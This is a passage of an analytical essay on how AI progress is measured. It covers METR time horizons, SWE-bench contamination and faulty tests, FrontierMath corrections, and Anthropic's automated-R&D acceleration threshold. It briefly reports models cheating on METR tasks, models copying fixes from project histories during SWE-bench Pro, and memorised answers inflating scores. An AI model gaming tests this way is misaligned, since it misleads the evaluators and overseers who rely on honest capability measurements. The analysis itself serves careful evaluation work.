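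Small differences in these estimates matter because of Anthropic's own threshold. In August, the company said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The AECI trend can't settle this, because its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values well above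 and below 2 and the ratio includes progress from every cause.

A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running thread, offers a different explanation. It attributes the industry's acceleration in 2024 mainly to OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic got the same benefit a year later. If it did, the length of Anthropic's acceleration is not strong evidence that AI caused it, because OpenAI's acceleration also lasted, even though AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain it.

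This explanation fits the lower ratio for all developers and the steady public trend up to September 2026. It would fit less well if the industry's record also began to rise faster. Globaia gives a public ECI score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. That score is six or seven points above an extension of Epoch AI's line. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI had refitted the index since September. The excess also comes from a single model again.

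## METR's time horizons and the choice of starting date

METR's time horizon is measured in the time a skilled person needs for a task, which is a more natural unit than a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no meaning outside the index. The time horizon trend also seems to have steepened in 2024, but the apparent size of the change depends heavily on the starting date the analyst chooses.

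### From human hours to a single number

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has succeeded, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR (2026) fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

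p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. The chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of 12.0 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two values imply a β of about 0.6. The curve then predicts 98% success on a one-minute task and 46% on a 16-hour task.

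The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works on it, and models usually work several times faster than people. A model's success rate also varies among tasks near its 50% horizon, rather than being 50% on each. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

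On a linear axis, a steadily doubling time horizon looks flat for years and then shoots up, because each doubling adds as many hours as the previous record. GPT-5.2 set a record of about 5.9 hours in December 2025, and Opus 4.6 doubled it two months later by adding another 6.1 hours. That single doubling looks like a huge jump in hours, though the record had already doubled between six and seven times from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

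### Three starting dates, three rates

In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods, all ending with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The yearly growth and the forecast in the table are calculated from those doubling times, and the forecast starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of 4.9 hours.

| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
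| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 20 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 41 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 114 hours |

Forecasters have to choose between these rates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. She chose a figure only a little above the long-run trend because she wasn't sure that the recent pace was really faster. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, since Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

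A break in 2024 would make the later fits steeper, but so would other patterns, such as a smooth acceleration, in which every later starting date gives a faster rate without a break. The three fits also share much of their data, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Evidence for a break would have to come from a formal test like those on the ECI.

The starting date matters so much because progress was nearly flat at first. On the new suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o had reached only about 5 minutes by May 2024. Eighteen months later, Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes. A fit that starts in 2023 includes the whole flat period, while a fit that starts in 2024 leaves most of it out.

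Doubling times measured over short periods are also more sensitive to errors in a single model's score. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon was 170 to 729 minutes. Using only GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 93 days, but it could be from 78 to 110 days if the true value lies within that interval. Using only Opus 4.5 and GPT-2, which managed tasks of about two seconds in 2019, the doubling time is 187 days, with a proportionally narrower range of 172 to 201 days.

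Some acceleration still seems likely. If GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon had doubled every 196.5 days, the record would have been about 113 minutes when Opus 4.5 came out. Even the lower end of Opus 4.5's interval is well above that. This is good evidence but not proof, because GPT-4's horizon is also uncertain, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes.

### What changed in 2024

*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January data, attributes the faster pace mainly to reinforcement learning. Developers had been using little computing power for it, so they could increase the amount quickly. The post predicts a return to the slower trend in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of total computing power and can't keep growing so fast. It also mentions Toby Ord's rival explanation, that models improved mainly because they used more computing power to answer each question.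 Ord's explanation predicts a slowdown too.

A comment on the post points out that the 80% horizon has a different shape. It appears to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly with the first reasoning models, and return to its earlier slope after o3 in April 2025. On this reading, the burst in 2024 was temporary, and closer to a one-time upward shift of the trend line than to a lasting change in its slope.

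METR's corrected data give this reading only limited support. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold, from 49 to 70 minutes. But 1.4-fold growth in ten weeks equals a doubling every 4.7 months, faster than the trend since 2019. The intervals for both 80% values are also wide enough to be consistent with a large gain or none.

Part of the gap between the two series may come from the logistic curve METR fits. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. These failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled.

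Measuring progress in human task time may have exaggerated the speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose at a nearly constant rate elsewhere on the logarithmic time scale. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

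The record crossed most of this easy stretch in 2024. It rose from about 5 minutes with GPT-4o in May to 40 minutes with o1 in December, three doublings of about 69 days each. The next three doublings, from o1 to Opus 4.5, took about 118 days each, compared with about 220 days between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If Fithian is right, the fastest part of the acceleration came largely from the measurement scale, but the later pace was still nearly twice the pace before GPT-4. This comparison rests on four models and assumes that difficulty rises equally fast on both sides of the easy stretch.

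The evidence for when progress sped up is therefore weaker than the evidence that it did. Epoch AI compared curves and found that separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted the horizons best, which favours September 2024 as the date of the change. But a few months of rapid gains in an easy part of the scale could also have contributed to that result.

### Old models, new values

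Some of the acceleration appeared when METR changed its tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 existing models. The table shows the horizons of four of these models, in minutes.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
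| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

None of these models had changed, but the older models' measured time horizons went down and the newer models' went up, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 rose from 25-fold on the original suite to 61-fold on the new one, which shortened the doubling time between those two models from 6.2 to 4.9 months.

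METR also changed its harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools. To separate the effect of the new harness from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the original tasks in both harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes in the old harness and 270 in the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR concluded that the harness accounted for only a small part of the differences and that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

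In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised steep curves. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.5's fell from 320 minutes to about 294, close to its original 289. The correction also makes the trend less steep, so the 88.6-day doubling time in the January table is probably slightly too short.

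Another source of error is the time humans need for each task. In METR's analysis, 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four of the true task length. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the time horizons of the newest models depend most on these long tasks. METR (2026) acknowledges that a consistent error in the long estimates could distort the measured acceleration in 2025.

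An error that changes all human task times by the same proportion does not affect the doubling time. If every task took humans twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double, but the trend would have the same slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's strongest professionals had attempted the hardest tasks. If they had, long tasks would look shorter than they are, which could change the doubling time.

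### At the edge of the suite

METR's task suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. At that length, the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 still predicts 37% success, so the suite lacks tasks long enough for the model to fail nearly every time. The upper end of the model's horizon therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

A shallow curve also turns small differences in success rate into large differences in the horizon. With Opus 4.6's slope, a model that succeeded on 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50% would have roughly twice the horizon. Ten percentage points is about three of the 31 long tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved Opus 4.6's estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

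METR's tests of other reasonable choices had similar effects:

| Treatment of Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | 12.0 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Tasks with published solutions left out | 7.2 hours |
| Both changes | 5.3 hours |

Leaving out the published tasks would remove most of the apparent jump from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6. Other models' time horizons generally changed by only 5 to 10% when these tasks were removed, so Opus 4.6's lead would shrink from about 100% to 10 to 35%. Almost all of this reduction comes from a few research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. The high scores may be real, but they reflect strength on one kind of task more than a doubling of the time horizon across tasks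 in general.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The interval for the model's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours had kept doubling every 88.6 days, the record would have been about 14 hours when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The interval is consistent with both no jump and a jump to almost four times the trend. It counts against the slower trend since 2019, which would have reached only about 8 hours by then.

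METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. METR's reviewers look for such attempts, which pass without doing the task as intended. Because the suite has few long tasks, their decisions about a few attempts can change the horizon greatly. The lowest and highest estimates are more than four doublings apart, which is over a year of progress even at the fastest rate in the January table.

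Time horizons are better suited to measuring growth over several years than jumps between neighbouring models. METR's confidence intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, so an apparent gain of 20 or 50% is weak evidence of a real improvement. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because the models attempt the same tasks. A very large jump would still be visible in the middle of the scale, where the suite has both easier and harder tasks. Near the ceiling, the data can show that a model has passed a certain level but not how far beyond it the model is.

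On November 20, METR extended its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Longer tasks should let METR measure longer time horizons, but the change from the original suite to 1.1 shows that new tasks can also change the slope of the trend. Values from the new tasks are comparable with the January ones only if METR also tests older models on the new tasks.

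### The UK's cyber horizons

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to its own cybersecurity tasks, using the 80% horizon. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The published values therefore understate what the models can do.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. New models can change the slope of the whole fitted line, so the lower estimate does not mean that progress sped up by that much in three months. The February fit also starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024. If the November fit went further back, part of the change comes from the later starting date.

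To check whether any one model was responsible for the February result, AISI left out each model in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon over about the same period. This agreement is reassuring because the two suites use different tasks, although both rely heavily on estimated human times for their longest tasks.

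Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both of AISI's trends. They were also the first two models to finish AISI's 32-step network test, so their high scores probably reflect a real improvement. But the size of the improvement is unclear because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

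The two models also came out within weeks of each other, so their scores fit a one-off jump and a faster trend equally well, as Mythos Preview's score did on Anthropic's index. AISI wrote in May that it was too early to tell which had happened.

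## SWE-bench and questions seen in training

METR could check Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by leaving out the tasks with published solutions. Nobody can do this with SWE-bench, the best-known test of software repair, because every problem in it has a published solution.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each problem is based on a bug report or feature request that the project's programmers have already resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The model gets the text of the report or request and the code from before the fix, and it has to change the code to resolve the problem. Some hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that everything else still works. The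 model gets credit only if every test passes.

Some tests in the original set of 2,294 problems were unfair, so OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each. OpenAI kept 500 and released them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

Scores rose quickly, slowed and then jumped. In 2023, a system built on GPT-3.5 solved 0.17% of the original problems. Within a year, the best system solved about 22% of them, and by October 2024 the best score on Verified was about 45%. In the six months to February 2026, the record on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Two months later, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, 13.1 points more than Opus 4.6. Better harnesses account for some of the long rise, and they are still changing. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a significant upgrade to Epoch AI's own harness in February 2026.

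### How contamination produces a jump

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or answers. Developers train models on public code, so a model may have seen the fix for a test problem in the project's history, its release notes or a copy of the benchmark. Anthropic filters test material out of its training data but still found signs of memorisation on three versions of SWE-bench.

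*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes this from a milder problem, task contamination, in which a model has trained on many examples of the same kind as the test questions. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may only need to complete a familiar pattern.

A simple formula shows what memory does to a score. Let s be the share of problems that the model could solve unaided, and m the share for which it remembers enough to pass. If memory is unrelated to difficulty,

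score = s + m · (1 − s)

Suppose two model generations could both solve 60% of the problems without memorization, but the newer one has memorized solutions to a quarter of them and the older one has memorized none. The score would jump from 60% to 70% with no gain in skill. Such a jump is most likely with a new generation, because developers usually train on newer and larger collections of text at that point.

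If both generations have memorized a quarter of the problems, contamination instead understates the improvement, and a real rise from 60% to 80% appears as a rise from 70% to 85%. Contamination always raises the score, but it exaggerates progress only if the newer generation has memorized more of the problems than the older one.

### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that was missing from the problem description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the correct detail that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

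OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in Verified, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the lines the fix changed, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled a problem's description and fix from its ID. GPT-5 could see the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The results show that all three models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI did not publish how many, so it is unclear how much this raised their scores.

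The audit also found faulty tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, and OpenAI concluded that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need. For example, one problem asked for a feature in a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests failed any solution without a function named "get_annotation", a name that is not in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The remaining seven had other faults.

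If no honest solution can pass those 82 problems, a perfect programmer would score 418 out of 500, or about 84%. Progress from 74.9% to 80.9% may therefore have been slow partly because few solvable problems remained.

The 84% ceiling is approximate. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and faulty tests are one reason a model fails. The 59.4% rate therefore doesn't apply to the other 362 problems. Some of those may have faulty tests too, especially if o3 passed them from memory. A score could also exceed the ceiling, because a good programmer can sometimes guess the required name from the project's naming conventions.

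Tests can also be too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stricter tests for Verified and ran them on 11,041 previously passing solutions from 30 leading systems. The stricter tests rejected 19.8% of these solutions, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. A score of 80% can therefore include wrong solutions as well as leave out correct ones.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

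OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any flaws in the other 445.

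Some of the broken tasks make the benchmark easier because their tests accept incomplete work. The agents put 4.1% of all tasks in this category, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Excluding these, 23 to 25% of the tasks have faults that could block a correct solution, which would limit legitimate scores to about 75 to 77%. The record was already 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. Most of that rise can't come from the broken tasks, since they were broken for the older models as well.

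Models can also find answers during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Copying inflates a score even if the model never saw the problem in training.

### Testing what a model remembers

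One way to detect contamination is to withhold information a model needs and see whether it still succeeds. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the project's name and the text of the report and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the problems in Verified, compared with 55% for problems from seven other popular Python projects.

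In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) found a wider gap. Given only the issue report, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet named every file changed by the real fix in 63 to 65% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in 8 to 19% of those in SWE-rebench, a benchmark with regularly updated problems.

Part of this gap may come from fixes that involve more files. When Claude 3.5 also had a list of the project's files and needed to name only one correct file, it succeeded on 84% of Verified problems and 87% of the SWE-rebench problems from January 2025. Without the list, the rates were 73% and 35%. The model was evidently familiar with the 12 projects in Verified, but this could be general knowledge of the projects, which is useful to a real programmer and does not require having seen the test.

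Exact reproduction is harder to explain by better programming skill. Liang and colleagues showed models the code just before each change and asked them to continue it. The share of SWE-bench Verified problems where a model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly rose from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models stayed between 17 and 18%. Some changes are only a line or two long, though, and a better programmer would guess more of them correctly without having seen them.

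Anthropic ran a similar check on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools and 24.0% without tools or extended reasoning. Some of its longer answers without tools used deduction, so Anthropic treated the 15.1% success rate among short answers as a better upper limit on memorisation.

### Fresh questions

The most direct test uses questions that a model cannot have seen, either because they are newer than its training cutoff (the date its training data end) or because someone wrote them for the test.

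An early version of the first approach compared older and newer problems within SWE-bench. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the benchmark's creators, who found no link between a problem's date and its difficulty for models. That check doesn't work for current models, because their training data extend past the date of the newest problem.

GSM1k (2024) is the best-known example of the second approach. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, had people write over a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. Several families of smaller models did clearly worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

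The clearest recent result comes from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place in March, after Mythos Preview's training cutoff. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%, so memorised solutions cannot explain the 55-point gap. The contest has only six problems, and two of the three AI judges were Anthropic models. But the third judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of Mythos Preview's 60 solutions.

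### Rewritten questions

Changing an existing question takes less work than writing a new one. Most of the questions and answers in CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about charts from scientific papers, had ended up in Mythos Preview's training data. Anthropic altered 100 of the questions so that the right answer changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals.

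This suggests that a model can be trained on most of a test and gain little from it. But the standard error for a score of about 86% on 100 questions is already 3.5 points, and the altered items may have been slightly easier, so the check could have missed a benefit of a few points.

The same approach is harder with software, because the model can recognise the code as well as the question. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the reports, renamed files and functions throughout each project, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, while keeping the program's behaviour the same. The table shows the share of Verified problems that each of three models solved.

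| Model | Original | Report reworded | Names changed | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Most of the drop came from the new names. Rewording the report made almost no difference, so a contamination check that only reworded reports would have missed the effect. However, names carry meaning, and replacements such as "LedgerSuite" for "QuerySet" could have made the code harder for anyone to follow.

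To rule this out, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both before and after. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model solved about a quarter fewer Verified problems after the changes, and a proportional loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The number of actions the model took is better evidence, since it rose 76% on the altered Verified problems but only 8% on the altered new ones.

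These results concern the level of a score. To say anything about a rise, researchers have to make the same comparison for two generations.

### A difference of differences

Suppose an old and a new model each answer a set of public questions and a set of fresh ones.

| | Public questions | Fresh questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| New model | 80 | 66 | 14 |
| Gain | 20 | 8 | 12 |

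A real improvement should raise scores on both sets. The new model gained 8 points on the fresh questions, so the other 12 points of its gain on the public questions need another explanation. Contamination may have increased, or the developer may have trained the model on many problems like the public ones.

If the fresh questions are a little harder, both models score lower and the effect mostly cancels. A large difference in difficulty does not cancel. On the logistic curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, an improvement that takes a model from 60% to 80% on one test would take it from 5% to only 12% on a much harder one. The difference of differences would be 13 points (20 minus 7) even without contamination. Many replacements for SWE-bench are deliberately harder. DeepSWE's problems, for instance, take more diagnosis and more code, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

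Starting from similar scores, as in the example, removes that problem, but others remain. If 30% of the fresh questions were broken, as in SWE-bench Pro, no model could score above 70 without cheating. A rise from 58 to 66 would then mean going from 83% to 94% of the sound questions, a larger improvement on the logistic curve than the one from 60 to 80.

Small samples are another difficulty. With 500 questions in each set, the standard error of the 12 points is about 4 if the four scores are treated as independent. With only 100 fresh questions, it is about 7, and the result is no longer statistically significant. The SWE-rebench samples described above had between 50 and 110 problems.

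Liang and colleagues also tested 217 newer problems from the same 12 projects, so this calculation can be done with real data. The values in the table come from their charts, which differ somewhat from the ranges in their text.

| Measure | Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus | Newer problems, same models | Difference between gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a correct file | 60% to 73% | 44% to 56% | 1 point |
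| The same, if the report mentions no file | 50% to 66% | 31% to 47% | 0 points |
| Word-for-word overlap with the real fix | 15.0% to 34.9% | 9.8% to 18.2% | 11.5 points |

Claude 4 Opus reproduced far more of the official fixes, and the increase was much larger on Verified. Its gain in finding the right file was about the same on Verified and the newer problems, so more memorised text did not give it an extra advantage on Verified at this task. But the newer problems are new only relative to SWE-bench, and Claude 4 Opus may have trained on many of them. That would raise its gain on the newer problems and make the difference between the two gains look too small.

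### Memory and skill in the jump to 93.9%

Mythos Preview is probably both contaminated and much better than its predecessor. Memorization alone could explain its 13.1-point lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified only if it had memorized the answers to about 68% of the problems that Opus 4.6 failed. The Olympiad result also shows a large real gain, though in mathematics rather than coding.

Anthropic tried to measure directly how much memory contributed to the scores. An AI auditor compared every solution with the official fix and estimated the probability that the model had copied it. Anthropic then removed every problem for which any model's solution looked suspicious. At its reference setting, this filter removed 8 to 15% of each benchmark and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead by at most 3.5 points, so at least 9.6 points of its 13.1-point lead on Verified remained.

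This method catches copied text but could easily miss a model that remembers one detail, such as the name "edit_only", and writes the rest itself. On a problem with faulty tests, that detail may decide whether the solution passes. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, used a similar comparison and found that models' tests shared only about 10% of their added lines with the official ones, but acknowledged that this did not rule out contamination.

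Memory could have helped more on the faulty problems. OpenAI's audit found 82 of the 500 problems faulty. Mythos Preview solved about 470, so it must have passed more than 50 of the faulty ones, even if it solved all the other 418. Those passes are worth at least 10 points of its score, and each could come from memory, a good guess or a mistake in the audit. Opus 4.6 may have passed some of the same problems, so we cannot simply subtract 10 points from Mythos Preview's lead. Running both models on sound problems from the same 12 projects, all newer than either model's training data, would give a much better estimate of the lead.

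## FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and changes to the test itself

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, also turned out to contain many faulty problems. Epoch AI repaired or removed them, which improved the benchmark but left two separate series of scores, one from before the changes and one from after.

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of research-level problems. According to QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, the record was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The record was 48% in May 2026, so progress seems to have sped up from about 4 percentage points a month to 12. However, the two earlier scores come from the original 50 problems, and Astra's comes from a corrected set of 43.

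### The FrontierMath correction

According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a second version on June 12 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, it corrected 12, removed 7 and left 31 unchanged, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

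As on SWE-bench Verified, the faulty problems limited how high a score could go. Epoch AI bases its scores on the private problems, which numbered 48 in the original set and 41 in the corrected one. If all 19 faulty problems were private and no model earned credit on them, the highest possible score would have been 29 out of 48, or 60%. The May record of 48%, or 23 problems, would then be 79% of the 29 sound ones.

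| Date | Published record | Estimated share of sound problems |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 5% | 7 to 10% |
| May 2026 | 48% | 79% |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | 97.6% |

By this estimate, the record rose by about 7 points a month until May and by less than 5 points a month after that. The apparent acceleration disappears, although some slowing was inevitable as scores approached 100%.

Comparing models with scores on both sets is a better way to join the series. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces Epoch AI's statement that it had tested some notable older models on the corrected problems. Scores rose, but the rankings stayed broadly similar. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the original Tier 4 and about 72.5% on the corrected one.

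GPT-5.5's score rose more than the correction alone would predict. A score of 35% is 17 problems, or 59% of the 29 sound ones. Even if GPT-5.5 had also solved all 12 repaired problems, it would have reached only 71%. Some of the difference may be luck. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems in total. The settings may also have differed between GPT-5.5's two scores. If other models gained as much as GPT-5.5 did, the May record would be equivalent to more than 79% on the corrected set, and the later rise was even smaller.

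Digital Applied reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected Tier 4 set in June with 88%, which is 36 of the 41 private problems. Astra's 97.6% is 40 of 41. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about 12 to 22% of the time, depending on whether Fable 5 also missed the problem that Astra missed. Astra may be much better at mathematics than Fable 5, but a test on which it missed only one problem can't show how much better.

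Published scores can also change by a similar amount after a release. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's launch post for Astra first listed Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score as 87.8%, then 78%, and finally 83%. On 41 problems, those scores would correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers.

The test also changed during the original series. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, models were increasingly running out of tokens, so in November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold and re-ran only some recent strong models. In January 2026 it fixed two Tier 4 problems, and for one of them it re-ran only the models that had scored above 10%. These changes favour newer models, so they probably account for a small part of the rise from 5% to 48%.

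OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions, so contamination is possible. But five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. Astra missed only one problem in the whole corrected set, so it solved nearly all the withheld ones too, assuming Epoch AI kept them private.

### How a bridge run works

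A bridge run tests an old model on a new test, or a new model on an old one, to link the two tests' series of scores. Suppose an old model scores 40 on the old test and 46 on the new one, and a new model scores 60 on the new test. The like-for-like gain is 14 points, from 46 to 60. Comparing the published scores of 40 and 60 gives a gain of 20 points, but 6 of those come from the change of test.

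Both models took the new test, so the 14-point gain comes directly from their scores. Extending the old series requires assuming that the change of test affects both models equally. Under that assumption, the new model would have scored 54 on the old test.
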